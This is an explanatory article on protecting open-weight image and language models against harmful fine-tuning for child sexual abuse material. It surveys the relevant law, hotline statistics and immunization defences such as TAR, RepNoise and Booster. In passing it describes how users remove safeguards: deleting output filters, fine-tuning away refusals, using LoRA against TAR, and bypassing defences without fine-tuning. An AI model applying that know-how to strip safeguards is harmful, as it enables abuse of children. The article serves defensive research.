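# Protecting AI models against harmful fine-tuning without access to the harmful material

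## What fine-tuning resilience is and why open models need it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. People usually change one by fine-tuning it, which means training it briefly on new examples. An illustrator can fine-tune an image generator to draw in a house style, and an offender can use the same procedure to make it produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Harmful fine-tuning is further training that gives a released model a harmful capability or restores one. A model has fine-tuning resilience if harmful fine-tuning fails or takes much more effort, while the model stays useful and people can still fine-tune it for harmless purposes.

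Most methods for making a model resilient to harmful fine-tuning start from examples of the harm. This is a serious obstacle for CSAM, because hardly anyone may lawfully hold it. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore call for ways to obstruct harmful fine-tuning that need no access to the harmful material. The authors work at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-safety technology.

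### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A large model has billions of them. The code that runs the arithmetic is short and generic. Nearly everything that separates a trained model from a useless one is in the weights, so anyone who has the file containing them has the model.

Training sets the weights. The developer chooses a loss, a formula that turns the gap between the model's output and the wanted output into a single number, where lower is better. Calculus then gives the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

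θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the model's weights, L is the loss on a small batch of examples, and η (the learning rate) controls the size of the step. Training from scratch starts with random weights and repeats this step an enormous number of times over a very large dataset. Fine-tuning applies the same rule to weights that already work. It needs far fewer examples and steps, because a model that can already draw faces, fabric and light only has to learn the new part. The rule is the same whatever the examples show, so harmful fine-tuning needs as few examples and steps as the harmless kind.

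Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The original weights are stored in large tables, or matrices. To a matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the network computes with W + BA and training changes only B and A. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers, while a 1,000 by 4 matrix B and a 4 by 1,000 matrix A hold 8,000 in total. The result is a small file that people can share separately and attach to their own copy of the model.

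Most of the models discussed here are text-to-image diffusion models. During training, the developer takes a captioned picture, adds random noise to it, and has the network predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. The loss is the squared error of the prediction. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. The model can often depict combinations of things that no training caption put together, an ability called concept fusion. A developer who removes every example of a harmful thing from the training data may therefore still end up with a model that can depict it.

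### Why refusals and filters do not bind someone who holds the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen each prompt, inspect each output and close an abuser's account. These controls depend on users reaching the model through the company, so they stop working once a user has a copy of the model.

The output filter is usually a second, smaller program that checks the finished picture and blocks it if it falls into a forbidden class. When the model runs on someone else's computer, the owner can delete the filter, which is only a few lines of code. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) write that users of diffusion models can switch off built-in filters with minor changes to the code, and that no central authority can restrict what users do after the download.

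Refusals are harder to remove because they are built into the model's weights. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, but this is ordinary fine-tuning, often a modest amount at the end of a long training run, and more fine-tuning can undo it. Kale and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such interventions were easy to reverse. The training mostly changed when the model produces harmful content, and left in place much of what it needs to produce it.

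### Three requirements

Suppose a developer alters a model's weights θ₀ before release to get protected weights θₚ. The protected model counts as resilient only if it meets three conditions.

- **Ordinary performance survives.** On the tasks the developer built the model for, θₚ does about as well as θ₀.
- **Harmful fine-tuning fails.** An attacker who starts from θₚ gets a far worse result than the same attacker would get from θ₀ with the same data and effort, bad enough to be of no use.
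- **Harmless fine-tuning still works.** Someone with a legitimate task reaches about the same quality from θₚ as from θ₀, in about the same number of steps.

Kale and colleagues state the last two conditions as an ideal for text-to-image models. They also say that measuring and reducing the loss of usefulness that safety methods cause is critical for adoption, which amounts to the first condition. Any two of the three are easy to satisfy together, so the definition is worth testing on some awkward cases.

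If any gradient step ruined a model's output, offenders would gain nothing from fine-tuning it, and the model might still draw beautifully as released. It wouldn't be resilient in the sense used here, though, because an illustrator couldn't fine-tune it on a house style either. Preventing all adaptation may be justified for some releases to protect children. But adaptation is a large part of what people want from open weights, and users who can't adapt one model will tend to pick another that lacks the protection.

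A model that merely refuses harmful requests performs well and is easy to fine-tune for harmless tasks, but it is also easy to fine-tune for harmful ones. It therefore fails the most important requirement, however firmly it refuses at release.

Whether a model is resilient to harmful fine-tuning depends on how much effort the attacker can spend. Let H(θ, T) be the quality of the harmful output that an attacker gets after T gradient steps from weights θ. A protected model with weights θₚ is resilient up to a budget T_max if H(θₚ, T) stays low for every T up to T_max. A model that resists for 100 steps but not for 10,000 is therefore resilient only at the smaller budget, and a defender who stops testing at step 100 can't tell it from one that would resist indefinitely. Step counts can also make a defence look stronger than it is. If each step takes one second on the attacker's machine, 10,000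 steps take under three hours, which would hardly deter a motivated person. A claim of resilience therefore needs to state the budget and the number of steps that the unprotected model would have withstood.

### Which attackers the definition covers

The attacker has the complete model, including the weights, the code and usually a published description of the architecture. They choose the fine-tuning method (full or LoRA), the learning rate and the number of steps, and can start again from a fresh copy whenever an attempt fails. The defender should assume that they also know how the defence works. They have the harmful examples too, because they ignore the law that bars the defender from using such material. However, they don't have a large developer's computing budget.

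The defender moves once, before release. After that they can't watch the attacker, patch the copies already downloaded or call them back.

Fine-tuning resilience does not address several kinds of attacker. Someone with the data and computers to train a comparable model from scratch can ignore the protected weights, so no protection of the weights can make an attack more expensive than that training. A much more ordinary attacker can download a different model. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that many older models whose developers never filtered CSAM from the training data remain easy to get, and a resilient new release does nothing about those. Its value grows only as the unprotected models fall behind in quality. Others misuse a model as released by wording prompts to get round its safeguards, which is a separate problem. People can also alter a model's behaviour without fine-tuning, by changing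 its weights or its internal computations directly.

### The scale of the harm

Kale and colleagues support their case with figures from two hotlines, organisations legally authorised to receive reports of CSAM, though both figures need some correction. They write that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023–2024. They also report that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain saw a 400% increase in reports since 2024.

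The NCMEC comparison covers January to June of each year, with 6,835 reports in 2024 and 440,419 in 2025, based on HSToday's figures in *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI*. But Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explained in January 2026 that NCMEC's form had a single "Generative AI" box, which Amazon ticked hundreds of thousands of times for suspected matches to already known CSAM in data meant for training its models. None of those reports concerned AI-generated images. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Amazon filed 380,000 of about 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, so at least 78% involved no AI-generated CSAM. Amazon had also set its scanner to over-report, and many of the matches were false.

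Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of actual AI-generated CSAM were few. The full-year breakdown in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* partly supports this. Of 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025, 1.1 million came from Amazon and contained nothing that investigators could act on. Among the rest, just over 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM. Another 30,000 concerned attempts to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt, and 145,000 concerned the use of AI to engage with or alter an existing CSAM file. In about 133,000 more, NCMEC couldn't tell how AI was involved. There were 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023, so the growth is real, but far smaller than the 2025 total suggests.

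The IWF's 400% increase compares 210 web pages in the first half of 2025 with 42 a year earlier, as The Japan Times reported. The full-year rise was smaller, from 193 reports to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as realistic child sexual abuse, only 14% more than the year before, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). But IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) records a rise in videos from 13 to 3,443. The newest figures, which cover only still images, are 6,310 for the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). If the second half matches the first, the annual total will have nearly tripled. AI-generated material is still a comparatively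 small share of all the CSAM that the IWF handles.

Even a small share can mean many children. According to NCMEC, investigators identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and in many of those cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

### Why this problem is urgent, and what makes it hard

Kale and colleagues list 15 open problems in child safety and call resilience to harmful fine-tuning "imperative". Their main reason is that most AI-generated abuse material, and most models optimised to produce it, derive from open-source models. They add that offenders are already fine-tuning such models using LoRA tools with graphical interfaces, so the attack requires little expertise. The attack also harms past victims again, since a model fine-tuned on existing CSAM can produce new images of the same victim.

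The argument depends heavily on the claim about open-source models, but the paper gives no figure for it. The hotline totals can't supply one, because they don't separate images by the kind of model that made them. Company reports will tend to miss this kind of misuse, because when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model on a home computer, no service provider has anything to report until the images reach a platform. So the claim is plausible, but the evidence that offenders fine-tune open models is better than the evidence on how much of the material comes from it.

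Kale and colleagues ask how developers can post-train a generative model, meaning train it further after its main training run, to prevent fine-tuning on CSAM or on several CSAM-related concepts at once. They include the second case because of concept fusion, in which an attacker might fine-tune on both adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children. A developer can't simply block both, because each has lawful uses by itself. Kale and colleagues found that this joint case was largely unexplored and that strategies against LoRA, as opposed to full fine-tuning, were lacking.

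Existing methods often build resilience by training on the task they are meant to obstruct. Commonly, the defender simulates attacks by fine-tuning the model for harm, then adjusts the weights until such fine-tuning works poorly. For many harms, a research team can assemble the examples this requires. But with narrow exceptions, defenders are not allowed to possess CSAM, even though attackers have it.

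## What the law forbids researchers to hold, generate and train on

A defender who wants to protect a model against fine-tuning on CSAM might want to hold the material, train on it, have a model generate it, and keep a model that someone has adapted to produce it. The phrase "no access" does not distinguish between these activities, but the law treats them separately, so a protective method that needs one of them may be lawful where a method that needs another is not.

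Kale and colleagues set out who may do what, mainly under American law:

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | No, with limited exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Access hashes of CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train on CSAM | No | No, with limited exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

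Platforms compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files, to spot copies of known images without storing the images. American and British law treat possession of an adapted model very differently, but the table has no row for it.

### The four acts in American law

Section 2252A of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly possess, receive or distribute "child pornography", the statutory term for CSAM. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) lists narrow exceptions that limit the liability of bodies such as NCMEC, but none is a general exemption for research. A company that finds CSAM on its service must report it and retain it for a time, but this duty doesn't entitle the company's engineers to experiment on it.

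Section 2252A does not make training on CSAM a separate crime, but researchers can't legally do it because they would first have to hold the images. The exception in the table concerns detection. According to Kale and colleagues, companies may in certain cases extract embeddings from CSAM found on their own platforms and use them to train detectors. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to summarise an image. This exception is much narrower than permission to fine-tune an image generator on the images.

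The law on generating the material is more complicated than the "No" in the table. In 1982 the Supreme Court allowed states to ban sexual images of real children because making them harms those children. In 2002 it struck down a federal ban on images that only appear to show a minor, because such images can be made without involving a child. Congress responded the next year by banning computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from real ones. When Pfefferkorn wrote in February 2024, no court had ruled on whether the new wording was constitutional.

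Pfefferkorn's analysis comes down to three questions about a generated image:

- Is it legally obscene?
- Does it depict an identifiable child?
- Did the model that made it train on photographs of real abuse?

If the answer to any of these three questions is yes, the government can probably outlaw the image. Otherwise, it is probably protected speech. Obscenity depends partly on local community standards, but sexually explicit depictions of children usually qualify as obscene. The Constitution still gives some protection to people who possess obscene material privately at home, but not to people who possess photographs of real abuse.

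This leaves very little that a laboratory could safely use. Explicit, realistic images would be the most useful for training and also the most likely to be obscene. It is often impossible to find out whether a downloaded model was trained on CSAM. LAION-5B, a dataset that many developers used to train image generators, contained links to at least 1,000 known instances. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a real child was involved, but few universities would approve a project just because an acquittal was likely. So the right working rule is not to generate this material, even though the law does not forbid all of it.

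Pfefferkorn found that federal CSAM law did not cover possessing or sharing models trained on abuse photographs. A LoRA file, for example, contains learned numbers and no pictures. Pfefferkorn proposed a narrow new offence to cover such models, and later legislation or court rulings may have changed the law. Even without such an offence, a researcher who looks for these models takes a risk, because the places that offer them may also offer CSAM, and running one of the models would produce more.

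### Section 72 of Britain's Crime and Policing Act

In Britain it was already illegal to make, possess or distribute AI-generated CSAM. The models that offenders had fine-tuned to produce it were still legal, according to the government's May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 72 of the Act is meant to change that in England and Wales by adding a new offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003.

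The new section 46A makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation ...", or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The Act calls it a CSA image-generator. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover a complete model or a small LoRA file. "CSA images" covers photographs, images that look like photographs, and certain drawings and other non-photographic images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a fine, or both. Company directors and managers who consent to or connive in the offence are also liable. Sections 73 and 74 create parallel offences in Northern Ireland and Scotland, although the Scottish offence excludes non-photographic images.

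A person accused of the offence can escape conviction by proving one of these defences:

- They did not know, and had no cause to suspect, that what they possessed or supplied was a CSA image-generator.
- Someone sent it to them unasked, and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.
- They acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings.
- They acted for the intelligence agencies, or for the online safety work of Ofcom, the communications regulator.

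The law also protects internet services that store users' files. A site that hosts models for download commits no offence if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly on finding out.

None of the defences mentions research. A researcher would probably rely on the crime-prevention defence, which fits reasonably well because the work aims to stop people making CSAM. But the researcher would have to prove the defence, and it's hard to predict how a court would treat an experiment whose benefit is uncertain and years away. The Act separately lets ministers permit organisations to hold such models for testing.

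The factsheet says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". Section 72 contains no exemption for developers, so that assurance depends on the words "for use for creating". The developer of a general-purpose image generator doesn't adapt it for CSAM merely because someone else later does. This argument is weaker for a copy that a defender has deliberately fine-tuned towards CSAM, even for a good reason.

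The same Act covers "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images. The government's overview of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes the offence as making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply these tools, and the Home Office's police guidance is titled *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). Neither the overview's description nor the guidance's title mentions possession. For CSAM, section 72 makes possessing the model a crime in itself.

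It is unclear whether section 72 is in force. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but under section 255 most provisions start only on dates that ministers set. The law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that only certain provisions started on 29 June. In late August the official online text still marked section 72 as "prospective", meaning it had not started. Ministers have brought other parts into force since then, so a researcher in Britain would need to check the latest commencement regulations.

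### Liability for publishing a model in Germany

A researcher who never handles CSAM may still face legal risk from releasing a model. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, asked when a publisher might be liable because someone else used the model to produce CSAM. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars applied German criminal law, chiefly section 184b of the criminal code, to invented scenarios. The two pairs worked separately, then compared answers and resolved the differences.

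In the basic scenario, a user downloads a general-purpose image model and generates realistic CSAM at home. The user is the main offender. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting, whether they are a researcher, an independent developer or the legal representative of a company. The company itself can't be guilty, because German criminal law applies only to individuals. A publisher who foresees the misuse and accepts it may have the intent needed for a conviction, but carelessness is not enough.

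The publisher's safeguards are therefore evidence of whether it accepted the risk. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues consider liability unlikely if the safeguards are state of the art and reduce the risk to a tolerable level. If they are missing or outdated, a court might infer that the publisher accepted the risk. For a downloadable model, the test applies at the time the user downloads it, so weights that a researcher put in a permanent archive could meet the standard on publication day and fail it two years later. Terms of use that forbid CSAM don't protect the publisher, and might even help to prove that it saw the danger.

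When a third party modifies a model through harmful fine-tuning, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, because the original developer is further removed from the crime. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues don't rule out liability for the original developer, though.

These conclusions are predictions. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues know of no pending criminal case against a provider of generative AI, and accept that other German lawyers may disagree. Their concern has a precedent. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of the internet provider CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because users had reached CSAM through the service, though a higher court overturned the ruling the next year.

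The safeguards they recommend include clean training data, training the model to reject harmful requests, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They do not mention resistance to fine-tuning. If such resistance became practical, prosecutors might treat it as part of the state of the art, and publishers would then have a legal reason to install a protection they can't lawfully test on the real material.

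### Three hard cases

Suppose a defender obtains CSAM, fine-tunes a copy of a model on it to simulate an attack, uses the result to strengthen the original, and then deletes both the images and the copy. In the United States, the defender has committed the possession offence before training starts. Section 2252A has a defence for people who promptly destroy the material or report it to the police, but only if they had fewer than three images, which is too few for a useful training set. The legal status of the fine-tuned copy is less certain because of the gap that Pfefferkorn describes.

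If section 72 is in force, adapting the copy could itself be an offence. The offence is complete once someone has adapted the model, so deleting it afterwards doesn't help. The defender could argue that they adapted the copy for study and not "for use for creating" CSAM, or rely on the crime-prevention defence, but nobody can be confident of either argument until a court considers it. The crime-prevention defence would not excuse possession of the images, which falls under older statutes with their own defences.

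Using lawful training data solves only part of the legal problem. Whether section 72 applies depends on what someone adapts a model to do, whatever data they use. A defender who tests for concept fusion by fine-tuning a copy of a model on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may therefore have made a CSA image-generator without ever holding CSAM.

A defender who holds no abuse images might have a model generate training examples. In Britain, making them is a crime. In Germany, the person who generates realistic CSAM is the main offender. Generating non-realistic images without intending to spread them is not criminal there, according to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues. But such images would be a poor substitute for the photographs an attacker would use. In the United States, legality depends on Pfefferkorn's three questions, with the difficulties already described. A laboratory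 that saves the generated images also possesses them, so the possession rules still apply.

Hashes of known CSAM are the easiest material for a developer to hold legally. American law treats stored data as a visual depiction if it is "capable of conversion into a visual image", and a hash generally contains far too little information for that. Developers may use hashes to remove known CSAM from a dataset, but they can't use them to simulate an attack, because fine-tuning an image generator requires the images themselves.

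Embeddings are harder to classify. Many image generators compress each picture into a form that part of the model can turn back into something close to the original. Storing these compressed versions would almost certainly count as storing the images. The embeddings that detectors use usually discard much more detail, but researchers have recovered rough likenesses from some kinds. Whether an embedding counts as CSAM is therefore unsettled, and may depend on how much of the picture someone can rebuild from it.

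### Other restricted data and the claim that CSAM is unique

Kale and colleagues argue that CSAM is unique because no other media in the United States is illegal to create, possess or distribute, and they say this is broadly true worldwide. This suggests that AI safety methods developed for other dangerous material may not work for CSAM. Four comparisons help to test the claim.

**Classified nuclear weapons information** is probably the closest parallel to CSAM. The American Atomic Energy Act defines this information by its subject, so a weapon design can count as restricted even if a private person worked it out or had a model generate it. Holding it and training on it require authorisation, and officials would presumably apply the same rules to a model that had learned it. Courts haven't settled whether the government can constitutionally stop people from publishing what they derived independently,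 since the government dropped the best-known case, against the magazine *The Progressive*, in 1979. A researcher with a security clearance and an official need can work with the real information on approved computers, but Kale and colleagues note that no clearance level gives access to CSAM.

**Export-controlled biology** is much less restricted. American export rules cover the technology for producing certain pathogens and toxins, and mainly limit whom a researcher may share it with. An American laboratory can generally hold the information, train on it and generate more, but it may need a licence before it sends the data or an adapted model abroad, or shares controlled technology with foreign staff. Public information is mostly exempt. Separate rules govern the possession of dangerous organisms.

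**Medical records** are restricted to protect the patient. The American privacy law HIPAA limits how hospitals, insurers and their contractors use and disclose them, so training on identifiable records usually needs the patient's permission or a waiver from a review board. Researchers can also use records with the identifying details removed. It is legal to generate fictional records and to keep a model that can produce them, provided the model doesn't reveal real patients' data.

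The law on **terrorist publications** differs greatly between countries. Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist. That would cover many training sets, and probably also instructions that a model generates and a researcher saves. It is unclear whether a model's weights would count as a record. Researchers cannot apply for a licence, but a reasonable excuse is a defence, and the Act lists academic research as one. The United States has no comparable general ban on possessing such publications.

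So the claim about American law is strong for possession. Other obscene material is illegal to distribute, but people may generally possess it at home. Federal law also bans making and distributing certain videos of animal cruelty, but not possessing them. The claim is weaker for creation, because some entirely computer-generated images are probably protected speech.

Besides a terrorism offence, England and Wales now have offences of possessing certain pornography, including depictions of strangulation and simulated incest. IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026) reports that these offences took effect on 6 November. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives guidance on both possession and publication.

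More importantly for a defender, the laws differ in how a researcher can get permission. An AI company can hire people with security clearances, apply for an export licence or ask a review board for patient records, and then simulate an attack with the real data. American law offers no similar licence for CSAM, so the company would have to work with a hotline or the police, and of those two only the police may generate the material.

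## Where the standard defences use the harmful material

Developers can change a model's weights before release so that fine-tuning it towards a chosen harm works badly. Researchers call this immunization, and most versions of it need examples of the harm at more than one point in training.

### The two-level objective

Most immunization methods share a mathematical form, with an inner loop that simulates the attacker and an outer loop that trains the defence. The inner loop copies the current weights θ and takes K ordinary gradient steps on harmful examples. If φ stands for the weights of the copy, then

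φ₀ = θ

φₖ₊₁ = φₖ − η ∇L_harm(φₖ; D_in), for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1

L_harm is the loss that an attacker would use, so it falls as the copy gets better at the harmful task. D_in is a set of harmful examples. After K steps the copy has the weights φ_K, and the outer loop looks for the θ that minimises

L_keep(θ; D_safe) + λ L_resist(φ_K; D_out)

L_keep measures ordinary performance on harmless data. L_resist is small when the simulated attack has failed. The simplest choice is −L_harm, which is small when the attacked copy still does badly on harmful examples. The number λ sets how much ordinary performance the defender will give up for resistance. The defender updates θ, discards the copy and starts again, often hundreds or thousands of times.

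The standard defences use harmful data both to simulate the attack (D_in) and to test whether it worked (D_out). Defenders often draw D_in and D_out separately so that the model doesn't just learn to resist one particular batch. L_keep needs only harmless data, but using it without the other loss term is ordinary training.

Updating θ is difficult because φ_K depends on it through K successive steps. The exact gradient involves second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model. Many methods therefore assume that moving θ slightly moves φ_K by the same amount, and apply the gradient of L_resist at φ_K directly to θ. This avoids the second derivatives, but the gradient still comes from harmful examples.

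### Self-destructing models

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) presented an early version of this design. The goal was a pretrained model that would help an attacker no more than a model with random weights, but still do its intended job.

In the inner loop, a copy of the model learns the harmful task. The algorithm tunes the simulated attacker's learning rate, so the attack gets stronger during training. The outer loop lowers the loss on a desired task and raises the loss on the harmful task, averaged over several points in the attack. On a yes-or-no task, a model can reach a high loss by getting every answer wrong, but an attacker could then reverse the answers. The algorithm therefore corrects for reversed answers before it scores the attack.

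Henderson and colleagues tried this on a very small language model and a collection of professional biographies. They trained the model to identify each person's profession but resist learning to identify the person's gender. They first replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a model with random weights could learn the gender task from ten examples, and the defence would have had nothing to block. After the training, an attacker who could try 50 configurations did about as well on the gender task starting from the protected model as starting from random weights.

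The protection depended on the inner loop. When they removed it and only stripped information about gender from the model, fine-tuning brought the ability back as it would in an unprotected model. With 16 simulated steps, the protection held against real attacks of up to 1,000 steps. This is good evidence for simulating the attack, but it comes from only one small model and one classification task. They also didn't test whether people could still fine-tune the model for new harmless tasks, which resilience requires.

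The method needs a labelled dataset for the task it blocks. Henderson and colleagues assume that the developer has "data to approximate the dual use", and warn that collecting it is risky in itself and may distress the people who label it.

Later work on larger models found a weakness in using −L_harm as the resistance term. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a model trained this way learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps. The loss then came back down, so the defence would barely hinder an attacker who kept training.

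### Tampering attack resistance

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), has two stages. For dangerous knowledge, the defender first trains the model so that text on the restricted subject produces random activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output). Fine-tuning easily removes this safeguard, so the second stage applies the two-level training to the safeguarded model, with simulated attacks of 64 steps. Each point along a 64-step attack is also the end of a shorter attack, so one run gives the defender many attacks to train against.

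To avoid the early explosion, they changed L_resist. The new version rewards high entropy, meaning the attacked copy spreads its predictions over many possible next words and is close to guessing. The attacker's loss then stayed high throughout the simulated attack. L_keep combines the usual prediction loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the activations that such text produces.

TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta, using multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The scores below are averages over 28 fine-tuning attacks, some of them 5,000 steps long.

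| Restricted subject | Unprotected model | TAR after the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% |

This was far better than any of the other defences in the comparison, but in the biosecurity version, accuracy on unrelated subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.9%. Many users would reject a model that had lost 12 points of general knowledge, though Tamirisa and colleagues call the trade-off modest. A version meant to preserve refusals did less well. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

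TAR also failed against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA. This is a serious gap for child safety because offenders use LoRA. How well TAR works also depends on which attacks the defender anticipates. When the researchers left one kind of attack out of the biosecurity training, the average score after all 28 attacks rose from 31.3% to 50.2%.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues said in their 2024 preprint that attackers couldn't remove TAR's safeguards even after "thousands" of steps, but changed this to "hundreds" in the conference paper (2025). Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that TAR was better than no safeguard but unreliable, because the same attack could fail from one starting point and succeed from another. An attacker can keep trying until an attempt works, so average results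 make such a defence look safer than it is.

The biosecurity result matters a great deal for CSAM because the defence was trained without the hazardous text. For chemical security, Tamirisa and colleagues trained on a private collection of hazardous text. For biosecurity, they simulated attacks with about 7,600 passages on cell biology from a general text collection and about 54,000 from an existing biology dataset, and kept the hazardous biology text for testing. The defence still gave considerable protection against attackers who had more dangerous material. However, ordinary and hazardous biology share much of their vocabulary and background knowledge, and the test questions measured expert knowledge close to the hazard, not the hazard itself.

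### Representation noising

A defender can also use harmful data without simulating an attack. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from evidence that safety training leaves harmful knowledge intact deep inside a model. Their method, RepNoise, tries to destroy the knowledge throughout the network by minimising

L_keep + α L_noise − β L_harm

L_keep is the loss on harmless text. The term −β L_harm makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. L_noise measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise, and the method reduces this distance in every layer. The formula doesn't depend on a fine-tuned copy, so there is no inner loop. But L_noise and L_harm both still need harmful prompts paired with harmful answers.

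In the original tests, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on harmful questions and answers, then used a classifier to score its replies from 0 (harmless) to 1. After the attacks, the unprotected model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the RepNoise model between 0.08 and 0.13. A model trained only to raise its loss on the harmful material scored at least 0.74 after the larger attacks, no better than the unprotected model. RepNoise also stopped working when they left the earliest layers unchanged, which fits their view that the harmful knowledge has to be removed from the deep layers as well.

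Rosati and colleagues then tested the method on harms it hadn't been trained on. They withheld five of the dataset's 14 categories from the defence, including sexually explicit content. The defence still protected against these harms, and after an attack with the sexual examples the score was at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.53 without protection. This is limited evidence that the method would work for a harm whose examples the defender can't hold, because the withheld examples came from the same collection as the rest and had the same style of question and answer. When the attacker used a different collection of harmful questions, the defence failed. The researchers conclude that defenders are unlikely to have data close enough to the attacker's, and that this limits the method.

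Other groups have found that RepNoise gives much less protection than the original tests showed. In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a RepNoise model on mostly harmless data mixed with some harmful examples. It gave unsafe answers to 32.1% of harmful requests, compared with 33.7% for a model without special protection. Tamirisa and colleagues measured a 74.5% success rate for harmful requests after attacks on RepNoise. That is no better than the rate for their ordinary refusal-trained model, though the two results come from different base models.

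### Booster

Huang and colleagues went back to simulation but cut it to a single step. Let f(w) be the loss on harmful prompts with safe answers, and h(w) the loss on harmful prompts with harmful answers. Booster minimises

f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

The second h is the harmful loss after one step of harmful fine-tuning, where dividing by ‖∇h(w)‖ fixes the length of the step. The bracket is therefore the amount by which an attacker would reduce the harmful loss in one step. If the harmful loss is 10 before the step and 7 after it, the bracket equals 3. Booster is designed to make this reduction small by finding weights where the harmful loss has little slope, rather than weights where the loss is as high as possible.

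Each update needs three gradients: one of f, one of h at the current weights, and one of h after the simulated step. Both gradients of h are computed from harmful answers.

Booster is meant for companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload, where the harmful examples are a small part of the upload. With 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, it reduced the share of unsafe answers from 33.7% to 8.3%. With 2,500 examples, it reduced the share from 75.3% to 50.9%, so the protection weakened as the attack grew. Someone who downloads the weights can train only on harmful examples, for as long as they like, which is much harder to defend against.

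Booster needs little harmful data. With 50 harmful examples in the defence, 5.1% of answers were unsafe, about the same as with 5,000. With 20 examples, the share rose to 54%. These examples were text, and defending an image generator might take more or fewer. But a defender could not lawfully hold anywhere near 50 examples of CSAM.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Antibody* that Booster's update is a special case of their own, one where the strength of the protection stays constant instead of adjusting at each step. They argue that defences fixed before fine-tuning may not cope with long or aggressive attacks, so they add a second stage that gives suspicious examples less weight during fine-tuning. Only a company that runs the fine-tuning itself can use this stage. The method still assumes access to a set of harmful prompts with compliant answers.

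All these tests of language models measure what happens after fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that attackers could often succeed without it. Known ways of getting round safeguards without fine-tuning raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### IMMA

Among these five methods, only IMMA was designed for image generators. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, wrote the two-level problem as

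maximise over θ: L(x_out, c; θ, φ*), where φ* minimises L(x_in, c; θ, φ)

Here c is the concept to block, such as an artist's style, and x_in and x_out are separate batches of images showing it. L is the loss of the chosen fine-tuning method, and φ is what that method trains, such as LoRA's added matrices. The inner problem finds the attacker's best φ, and the outer problem changes θ so that even this φ gives poor results. In practice, the inner loop takes one gradient step at a time, continuing from where the previous round stopped. The outer loop changes only the layers that connect the text prompt to the picture.

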